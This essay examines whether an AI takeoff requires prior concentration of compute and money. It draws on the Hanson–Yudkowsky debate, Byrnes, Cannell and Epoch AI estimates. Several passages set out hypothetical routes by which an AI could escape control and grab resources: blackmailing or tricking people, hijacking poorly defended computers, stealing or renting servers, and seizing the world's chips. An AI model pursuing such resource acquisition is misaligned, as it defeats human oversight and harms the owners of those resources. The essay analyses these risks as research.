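# Does a runaway AI need concentrated computing power and wealth to become a threat?

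## The two claims and the resources they concern

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a stronger one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Researchers now call its end point superintelligence, a system that outthinks people in essentially every domain. A runaway AI is a system whose abilities or reach grow beyond what people can stop. Either a takeoff or a runaway AI could occur without the other, since people might keep control throughout a takeoff, and a system of modest ability might spread across computers faster than anyone could delete it.

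Takeoffs could differ in speed and in the number of leaders. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a slow takeoff as lasting months or years and a fast one as lasting days or even hours. Writers also call a fast takeoff a "hard takeoff" or "foom". The philosopher Nick Bostrom once defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers that speed very unlikely now, because training a new leading model takes about three months and compute, the computing power that AI work uses, is limited. A takeoff is unipolar if one system or organisation gains a decisive lead, and multipolar if several advance together.

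That limit is the root of a long-running disagreement, which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length in 2008. Some people think no AI could run away unless somebody had first gathered huge computing and economic resources in one place. Others think a superintelligent system would gather those resources itself.

### Concentration as a precondition

Set out step by step, the concentration-first argument runs as follows:

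1. AI systems become more capable only when someone supplies inputs, chiefly compute, money and research effort.
2. Going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take a very large amount of these inputs.
3. A small project cannot supply that amount, and neither can an actor whose resources lie scattered among many owners.
4. A takeoff is therefore unlikely unless somebody first brings the inputs together.

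The answer depends on what "enough" means. It could mean an absolute quantity, such as the minimum number of chips needed to build the system, or a share of the world's total, which depends on how much everyone else has.

In *There is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), argues that what matters is an AI's share of total computing power. A program can master the board game Go by playing against itself because the rules of Go don't involve computers and the opposing machine is outside the game. The real world includes the other computers, which may be modelling the new AI in return. Hotz imagines a trader who trains a huge model on past share prices and expects to be a billionaire by the end of the week. Hedge funds already do this, and most of the people running them are not billionaires. The trader would dominate only with more compute than the rest of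 the market combined. Hotz concludes that preventing a "51% attack on compute" is enough to avoid a sudden takeoff. The phrase comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone who holds most of a network's computing power can rewrite its records. He allows one exception, a trick that made a single group's computing 10²⁰ times more efficient, but he doubts that any such trick exists.

The market example supports a conclusion about dominance, but it is less reassuring about damage, because a party can lose a contest for control and still do a lot of harm in the process.

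### Concentration as a consequence

The acquisition argument turns the order around:

1. A superintelligent system would be better than people at the activities by which people obtain resources, such as earning money, persuading others, breaking into computers and inventing things.
2. Extra compute and money would help it with almost any goal, so it would have a reason to want them.
3. It would therefore gather resources even if it began with few.
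4. Concentration would thus be a result of superintelligence, and need not exist beforehand.

The second premise is the thesis of instrumental convergence. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, credits an early form of it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give some everyday examples in support of the first premise on the page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online material for their book (If Anyone Builds It). They say that an AI with an internet connection could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They add that when OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, so many users protested that staff were taken aback. The episode suggests that people will make an effort for a model that never tried to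 recruit them, but gaining control of a data centre would take much more than that.

### Where the arguments miss each other

Line 4 of the acquisition argument does not follow from the lines above it. The claim that a superintelligent system would gather resources concerns what happens after it exists, not what its makers needed to build it. A mining company may need one fortune to open its first pit and then earn a larger one from the ore. Similarly, a developer might use enormous data centres to create a superintelligent system that then gathers far more resources. In that case, both arguments would be correct, each about a different stage.

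Refuting the concentration-first argument requires a further premise, that an AI short of superintelligence could become superintelligent starting with modest resources. It might earn or steal a little money, rent more chips, improve itself and repeat the cycle. Or it might become more efficient on the machines it already has. "Instrumental Convergence", from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this second route, in which an AI confined to fixed hardware tweaks or rebuilds its own code.

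The researcher Steven Byrnes gives a much stronger version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects somebody to discover a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to that of the human brain, which could reach human level from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such a system, and the second premise of the concentration-first argument would be false. His evidence is the brain, whose basic design fits in a rather small genome and has nevertheless produced farming, science and rockets. This is fair proof that efficient general learning is possible, but it gives little idea of how close anyone is to the algorithm, and Byrnes does not defend his hardware estimate in the essay.

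### What AI companies already hold

In both arguments, resources start out dispersed, but AI companies may already have concentrated them. The usual unit for comparing their holdings is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 was around 16 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used about 1.7 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total.

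By share, then, no company came near the majority that worries Hotz, but some held a great deal of computing power in absolute terms. One million H100s would let a laboratory carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Three developers had more than a million by Epoch's median estimates. If a takeoff needs a fixed quantity of computing power, some companies may already have enough, and the concentration-first argument could be sound without offering any protection. A system that such a company built would also only need to gain use of its developer's resources, which is a smaller task than assembling them from nothing.

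### The kinds of resource

Training compute creates a model. A company uses it for several months before releasing a new version of a chatbot. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas for better models, for example by training a dozen small ones to see whether more textbooks in the training data improve answers to homework questions. Inference compute runs a finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a week's meals.

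*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other exploratory work. A latecomer who knows which ideas worked could in principle skip much of that spending, so going first may cost far more than following. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers (inference).

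Money matters mostly because it buys or rents the other resources. A chatbot subscription, for example, pays for time on someone's chips. Figures that Epoch AI drew from press reports suggest that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which together made up roughly 70% of the total.

Physical industry covers the mines, chip factories, power stations and workers on which the other resources depend. The same power station may supply both homes and a data centre. Industry is the slowest resource to expand, since a new chip factory takes years to build.

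### Three stages at which concentration might matter

The first stage is creating the system, which with present methods requires a great deal of compute for training and experiments. CeSIA expects that if the most consequential AI needs massive compute, only a few organisations will be able to train the underlying models. The case that concentration is necessary is strongest at this stage, unless Byrnes is right about the algorithm.

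Rapid improvement is a separate matter. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between AI writing better AI software, AI designing better chips, and AI and robots building more chip factories. Better software needs no new hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the same research organisation, Forethought, argues that a fixed stock of chips might not hold back software progress until late. Yet Davidson and colleagues expect software progress to concentrate power the most, because whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms can go fastest. Building more chip factories would spread power more widely, since it would involve suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and many other places. So an AI might improve quickly without acquiring new resources, but the outcome could still depend on who had acquired chips beforehand.

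Great harm may require much less than a takeoff. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI might gain that advantage through skill in one dangerous field, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or the manipulation of people, while remaining ordinary in others. Sotala points out that whoever commands a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. An AI might also act early, despite poor chances of success, if it expected a rival system to act first. These scenarios give good reason to think that catastrophe and domination require different resources, though Sotala does not estimate how many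 chips or dollars either would take.

Physical industry matters again for the most extreme threat, human extinction. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says AI systems would seemingly have to be self-sufficient before they could cause it, since somebody must keep the power on and the chip factories working. Byrnes thinks they would need very little preparation, because enough chips may already exist to run hundreds of millions of AI systems while they rebuild the rest.

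### Ownership, location and control

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, xAI built it and agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. xAI therefore owns the chips, Anthropic decides what runs on them, and the building is subject to American law. Ownership, use and legal jurisdiction can each be concentrated to a different degree. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but rented much of it to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. Most AI compute is in the United States.

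In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Barnett (2024) separates developing models, hosting them, and deciding what tasks they perform. A few firms could build every leading model while millions of users direct the copies. In 2024 Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated but that control looked more diffuse. This distinction matters for runaway AI because the fear of one misaligned agent stronger than the rest of the world presupposes unified control, which having few developers or few data centres would not be enough to produce.

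A commenter on the post objected that the layers form a chain, so whoever holds the hardware and software can cut everyone else off, and would probably do so during a takeoff. Barnett replied that a firm like Amazon depends on the revenue from its rented servers and cannot simply take them back, and that contracts could bind it further. This reply is convincing for ordinary business, but less so if a developer ever expects to gain more from running its own AI researchers than from serving customers. A company can also lose control without any change of ownership. Sotala describes a company whose AI officially only gives advice, but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by overruling it.

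### Evidence that would count

The concentration-first argument gains support if AI capability keeps rising with compute budgets, and if progress slows sharply whenever researchers cannot get more chips. A small group that independently matched the leading models on a few ordinary machines would count heavily against it. A cheap imitation of those models would count for much less, because the imitator relies on experiments that a richer company paid for.

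The useful evidence on the acquisition argument concerns systems well short of superintelligence, because they are the ones that would still have to reach it. Evidence that such systems obtained money, accounts or computers without permission, kept them when people tried to take them back, and used them to become more capable would support the argument. A program does not become more capable just by copying itself onto a stranger's computer. The argument would be weaker if systems with the skill and opportunity to take resources did not do so, or if owners reliably noticed the theft and reclaimed their machines.

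Counting chips can show whether companies already have enough compute for a given stage. Outsiders need information from inside the companies to learn how much of that compute the companies' own AI systems direct and how quickly a person could cut those systems off.

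## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: can a small project outrun the economy?

In November 2008, Robin Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to imagine they were venture capitalists considering an investment in a company called UberTool. The company has a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions of dollars repeatedly improving them. Apart from a few minor patents, it will sell nothing until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

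UberTool starts with modest resources and ends up with much of the economy, so the story tests the missing premise of the acquisition argument without involving AI. The discussion went on for weeks, with guest posts by the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later material.

### Hanson's case for the wider economy

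Tools have always helped people make better tools, and occasionally a set of them improves unusually fast. Hanson thought such bursts usually ended quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to do it, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

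Trade also makes it harder for a small project to outrun the economy. Hanson complained that futurists imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories and software because they underrate how much everyone depends on everyone else. A small isolated group becomes more capable over time, but a group that trades with the whole world stays far ahead of it. One team could outgrow everyone else only if progress in its field depended on that field alone and the field were powerful enough to let the team take over the world.

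Hanson also thought that innovations spread to competitors. Early humans left chimpanzees far behind because a useful change in the brain could not pass from one species to another. Farming and industry spread by imitation, so the first farmers and factory owners gained much smaller leads. He pressed Yudkowsky to explain why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs.

### Yudkowsky's case for a break with history

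Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's mouse made some tasks a little easier, but people still had to design the next mouse. The outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. People have built up science and technology for thousands of years without redesigning their brains. An AI that could rewrite how it thinks would not have this limit, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect growth to continue at the old rates.

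Yudkowsky did not claim that every self-improving program would take off. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more savings on the next pass. The total gain is then 24% after two passes and 24.8% after three, and it never exceeds 25%, because each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before.

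Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol k for this from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions each fission sets off. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. A self-improving AI might likewise behave very differently on either side of a threshold.

Eurisko, the best historical example, fell below the threshold. Douglas Lenat wrote the program around 1980, and it could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion of a war game without having previously played a human, but then ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky concluded that it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that opens up a whole range of problems at once. He may be correct, but Eurisko is evidence only that self-modification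 can stall, not of where the threshold lies or whether one exists.

Yudkowsky turned to evolution for evidence that a modest set of changes to a brain might produce an enormous jump in what it can do. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA by his figure and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have built cities. He called this only a light suggestion, since a few million years leaves time for many changes.

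Hanson's leak explanation fits the same facts, but it implies that an AI project's lead depends on how well it can keep its discoveries to itself. On Yudkowsky's account, the lead depends on how steeply ability rises near the threshold, and a few weeks might be enough. Yudkowsky added that rival AIs would have such different designs that they could hardly use each other's improvements. That barrier looks lower now than it did in 2008, because most leading systems are large language models.

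His post on "hard takeoff" also describes how an AI might gather hardware before it is superintelligent. He imagines one that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents computers and earns enough from half of them to pay for all of them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also take effect across far more hardware.

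The acquisition argument depends on this cycle, but the cycle also partly supports the other side. The AI in the story concentrates computing power before it becomes superintelligent, although no person has to gather it for the AI. The story also assumes that the AI is already slowly improving itself. Yudkowsky said he would not fear a program without real intelligence even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

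### Emulated workers and the supply of hardware

Hanson preferred to argue about whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in detail and run it as software. He expected dozens of groups to try once less than a billion dollars could buy a 1% chance of success. The winner would probably be no more than a year or so ahead. It would quickly cut the cost of its emulations by several orders of magnitude, but further savings would then be hard to find. Its shareholders might earn trillions, but rivals and leaks would keep it from taking over the world.

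Shulman thought that this overlooked what happens when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. From then on the project can copy its best researchers, and the only limit is the number of computers. He defined s as the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years, h as the project's hardware, and e as the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

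ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e depends on s because knowledge makes the emulations more efficient. If e rises in direct proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter. If e rises more slowly than that, growth loses pace.

In this scenario, the project makes its software breakthrough first and then has to find hardware. Shulman thought a government could hand over a large part of the country's server farms. A private firm could sell books, music and games without revealing who had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. Miller pointed out that a project could also rent hardware. If it needed only a thousand hours of computing, $300 million might rent about $3 billion worth of machines.

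Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. He said a firm can pay for research with outside money as well as profits, and a firm that uses its own emulations for research gives up the income from renting them out. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow what it needed. Shulman answered that a dollar would buy far more research for the one firm that knew how to make cheap emulations. This reply holds only as long as the firm can keep its secret, so the argument again depends on leaks.

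In a later post, Hanson conceded that a sudden lead was possible if the technologies needed for brain emulation arrived in a particular order. If scanning and brain modelling are ready before computers are cheap, emulations will replace workers gradually as hardware prices fall. If the last modelling breakthrough comes when computers are already cheap, the group that makes it could gain enormous wealth. People now call the second situation a hardware overhang. An overhang could occur with any kind of AI, because a much better algorithm could run immediately on chips that companies had bought for other purposes.

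### What the 2013 report added

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question about how much return an AI gets from investing its thinking in improving that thinking. He set out three possibilities along the scale of k.

With k below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle". If the return on effort is only its base-ten logarithm, for example, a million units of effort yield 6, and reinvesting those 6 raises the next return only to about 6.000003. With k slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted an economy that doubles in a month to a year.

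He favoured a k well above one. His main evidence was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence required exponentially more effort, the later step should have taken much longer. He admitted this was a great oversimplification. Evolution is also so unlike engineering that the comparison is weak evidence of how hard programmers, or an AI, would find the same steps.

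Delay also affects how fast a chain reaction grows. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a uranium pile come out late, and the Chicago pile could not have sustained its reaction without them, so it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would get quick returns from rewriting its own code or from buying or stealing time on existing servers, but slower returns if it had to wait for new chip factories. The installed stock of computers therefore matters to both arguments, because it determines how far an AI could go before it had to wait for something to be built.

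Yudkowsky asked everyone in the debate to write down the curves they believed in, so that they could use historical evidence to rule some out. He did not try to estimate k. Economists have since built formal growth models of the problem.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes revives the small-team scenario, nicknamed "brain in a box in a basement", which he says most AI safety researchers now regard as extremely unlikely or already refuted. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't think the scenario needs recursive self-improvement. He expects a brain-like algorithm so good at figuring things out that more training and a little extra work would carry it past human level. He thinks the dangerous part would already have happened by the time it was an excellent AI researcher.

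Byrnes guesses that training such a system from scratch would take a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), so his figure comes to around 2 × 10²², which ten H100 chips at full speed could perform in about three weeks. He estimates that getting from the algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that starts from language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the algorithm itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.

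Byrnes argues that other kinds of AI may not need the enormous data centres that language models have needed, because some learning algorithms get more ability than others from the same computing power. Researchers have already seen this when comparing transformers, the design behind language models, with older designs. He also thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which gives them a lot of ability quickly but makes it hard for them to go beyond what people know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language, but a language model trained on text with no grammar would not. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that any other method would need little computing power.

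Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist without anyone having found it, because some ideas take people a long time to find even though they look simple afterwards. He notes that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others developed an elegant framework. He expects language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that ordinary software does. If they end up doing much of the searching, though, an algorithm that needs little computing power could still come out of an expensive data centre.

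A commenter on the essay argued that a large cluster would still produce powerful AI first, because people will have a less efficient version of the same algorithm long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and somebody will run it on far more chips. The commenter expects that version to automate big parts of AI research more than a year earlier. Byrnes had already answered a similar objection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he wrote that most experiments happen on small machines and that a start-up or university group might bring a new method to human level with the hardware it had. That is plausible if the group keeps its work secret, but once it publishes a promising result, every company with a large cluster has a reason to try the method.

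### What a brain's worth of computing would cost

In the same 2023 post, Byrnes bases his low hardware estimates on a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses every second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 operations to do the work of each one. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes argues for the lower part of that range and treats 10¹⁴ as a safe upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card of the time, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. He gave a 75% chance that one such card could run an AI at human level and speed.

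Part of his reasoning is that imitating a machine's parts takes far more computing power than doing the machine's job. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. To imitate it perfectly, a programmer needed a processor a thousand times faster, while rougher imitations had played the same games on ordinary 1990s computers. Similarly, an AI would need to use the brain's methods but not reproduce the details of its cells.

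Byrnes's argument is weaker on memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card holds, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, but he kept his main estimates. The engineer Jacob Cannell told him that training would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of memory rather than arithmetic.

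Suppose, then, that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up and learning a profession takes

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

A chip such as the H100 also performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A thousand of them would supply the total in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, if all ran at full speed and the learning could be divided among them. Changing the starting assumption to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would shorten this to a little over a day, and changing it to 10¹⁷ would lengthen it to about three years.

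The calculation estimates the price of running a program that nobody has written. Cannell notes that the same amount of computing can produce a general AI, a weather simulation or noise, depending on the algorithm. GPT-4 used twenty times as much computing as the example requires, so if the estimate is even roughly right, AI companies have had enough hardware for years but have not known how to write the program.

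A lifetime total also leaves out everything a brain has at birth. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered how to build networks and adjust them after errors, but still need to learn about the brain's training signals, the many built-in goals that determine what each part learns. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce these signals, and the 10²⁴ FLOP include neither that work nor researchers' failed experiments. Even Byrnes's estimate for the gaming card applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, when engineers have had time to make it efficient.

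*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Byrnes, cites three estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold saving takes five to seven years. This makes his own thousandfold figure seem less extreme, though the estimates are for language models.

However, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested at small scale the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Their *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the progress came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. A researcher with a few chips could easily overlook such an idea. Byrnes replies that these gains reflect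 language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing. He argues that a brain-like algorithm would not share that dependence, but nobody can check this until one exists.

### Cannell's efficiency objection

Yudkowsky has long held that an AI could think using far less energy than a brain, which he estimates uses about half a million times more than the laws of physics require for its computation. Cannell disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), arguing that the brain is close to the Pareto frontier, where improving one property, such as energy use, worsens another, such as speed or size. He thinks computers that came much closer to the physical limit would have to be bulky, fragile or very hard to build.

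If brains leave little room for improvement, a sudden takeoff has to come from better software or more hardware. Cannell doesn't expect an enormous leap in software. Evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in many separate lineages, and AI researchers rediscovered the same basic solution, so he thinks a radically better one would be very hard to find. Byrnes disagrees, because nobody can yet explain how the human cortex works. Their disagreement is about whether today's neural networks already contain the brain's main tricks.

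Cannell calculated how far hardware would limit an AI's growth. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and assumed that each further level of ability would take ten times more. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million suitable chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Even if an AI seized all of them, it would not quite get one level above human in a week if the higher training estimate was right. At the lower estimate, it might climb three levels.

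One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objected that if animal brains are also efficient, then efficiency did not stop humans from becoming far more powerful than chimpanzees. This is a good reply to the claim that efficient brains rule out large gaps in power, but it doesn't address the calculation about chips. Another commenter expected better software alone to bring a tenfold to thousandfold improvement before hardware became the limit, probably over 6 to 12 months. That would be far slower than Yudkowsky's scenario of days, but it would still leave governments very little time.

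The calculation has quickly become outdated, as Cannell warned it would if chips kept improving. Running at full speed with no capacity reserved for customers, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a week. That is enough for one level above human, even using Cannell's higher figure for training compute. In 2023, seizing every suitable chip in the world would still have left an AI just short.

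## Frontier training runs: how concentrated they are and how fast the results spread

Cannell treated the world's chips as one pool that an AI might seize. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts rented chips as their owner's, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the figures.

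Use of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated too. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's triples, double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% of the total within five. The projection extrapolates from very few years of data, and the two companies would have to slow down as they ran out of chips to rent from others.

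### What the largest training runs cost

OpenAI used about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10²⁷, some fifty million times more, to train GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 model. *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) quotes these figures from the *New York Times*. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary is xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

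Epoch AI converts operations into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but a real training run achieves only a fraction of that speed, called its utilisation. Assuming 40% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 700 million chip-hours and costs $1.4 billion. Colossus 1, with chips equivalent to 300,000 H100s, would need a little over three months to complete it, while a university with a hundred H100s would need 800 years.

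The true cost to a developer may be lower, because newer chips do more work per dollar and developers that own their chips don't pay a rental company's profit. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates of the most expensive training run to date, counting only energy and wear on the hardware. By July 2026 the estimate was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

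The final training run is also a small part of the cost of leading. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than twenty times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Both 2026 figures include the cost of serving customers.

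A company's latest training run can be smaller than its last one while its total compute use grows. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, including experiments, because OpenAI expected its spending on research compute to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion. A company's research budget is therefore a better guide to what it costs to lead the field than the size of its latest run.

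All this is the strongest current evidence for the concentration-first argument. By Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had more computing power than any other developers at the end of 2025. The same three make the strongest public models today. This overlap is partly because successful models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But no small group has shown that it could have reached this level first.

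### Two effects of cheaper training

The price of any given ability keeps falling, which ought to help small groups catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this does not necessarily cost the leaders their lead. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h turns dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Performance here is directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. It usually rises smoothly, while practical abilities such as writing working code may appear suddenly.

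As the two functions improve, a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Whoever has the largest budget is then the first to reach a new level of performance and to discover what a model at that level can do.

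Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years, and a halving of the compute that language models need for a given ability every 10 to 25 months. Together these make training two to three times cheaper each year, and some later estimates are faster. If we take threefold a year as a round number, an ability that costs $1 billion today will cost $333 million after one year, $111 million after two, $37 million after three and about $12 million after four, which hundreds of companies could pay.

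The company that spent the first billion can meanwhile spend another. Its money now goes 81 times as far, so it is still 81 times ahead of the newcomer with $12 million, and the newcomer is still four years behind. In general, if everyone has the same algorithms and chip prices,

delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log 3

A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget stays about two years behind, however cheap training becomes. The delay grows if the leader's budget rises faster than the follower's, as Pilz and colleagues say it has in the past, or if the leader keeps its best algorithms secret.

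The value of a lead depends on the task as well as on the lead's size. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain there and others can catch up. In direct contests, a slight edge may be worth a great deal, and Pilz and colleagues give trading as a likely example. This is in tension with Hotz's hypothetical, in which a trader could dominate only with more compute than the rest of the market combined.

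Pilz and colleagues conclude from the two effects that if dangerous abilities require high performance, the largest spenders will encounter them first and everyone else will get them later. Society can use the time in between to prepare, for instance by having the leaders' models repair software before weaker models can attack it. They doubt that this would work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence even for someone with the better model.

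### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test of the access effect because outsiders can measure them directly and their developers often publish training details.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, provided the best-known example. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on its earlier V3 that works through a problem at length before answering, much like OpenAI's o1 of a few months earlier. The technical report on V3 gave the cost of its final training as $5.6 million at rental prices, using 2,048 Nvidia chips for less than two months. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, as the report noted, though many readers took it as the price of catching up with OpenAI. Even so, the cluster was tiny by the standards of the companies above.

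Epoch AI combines many tests into one ability score for each model and lists the model's training compute when it can estimate it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about eight points on the ability score.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
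| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

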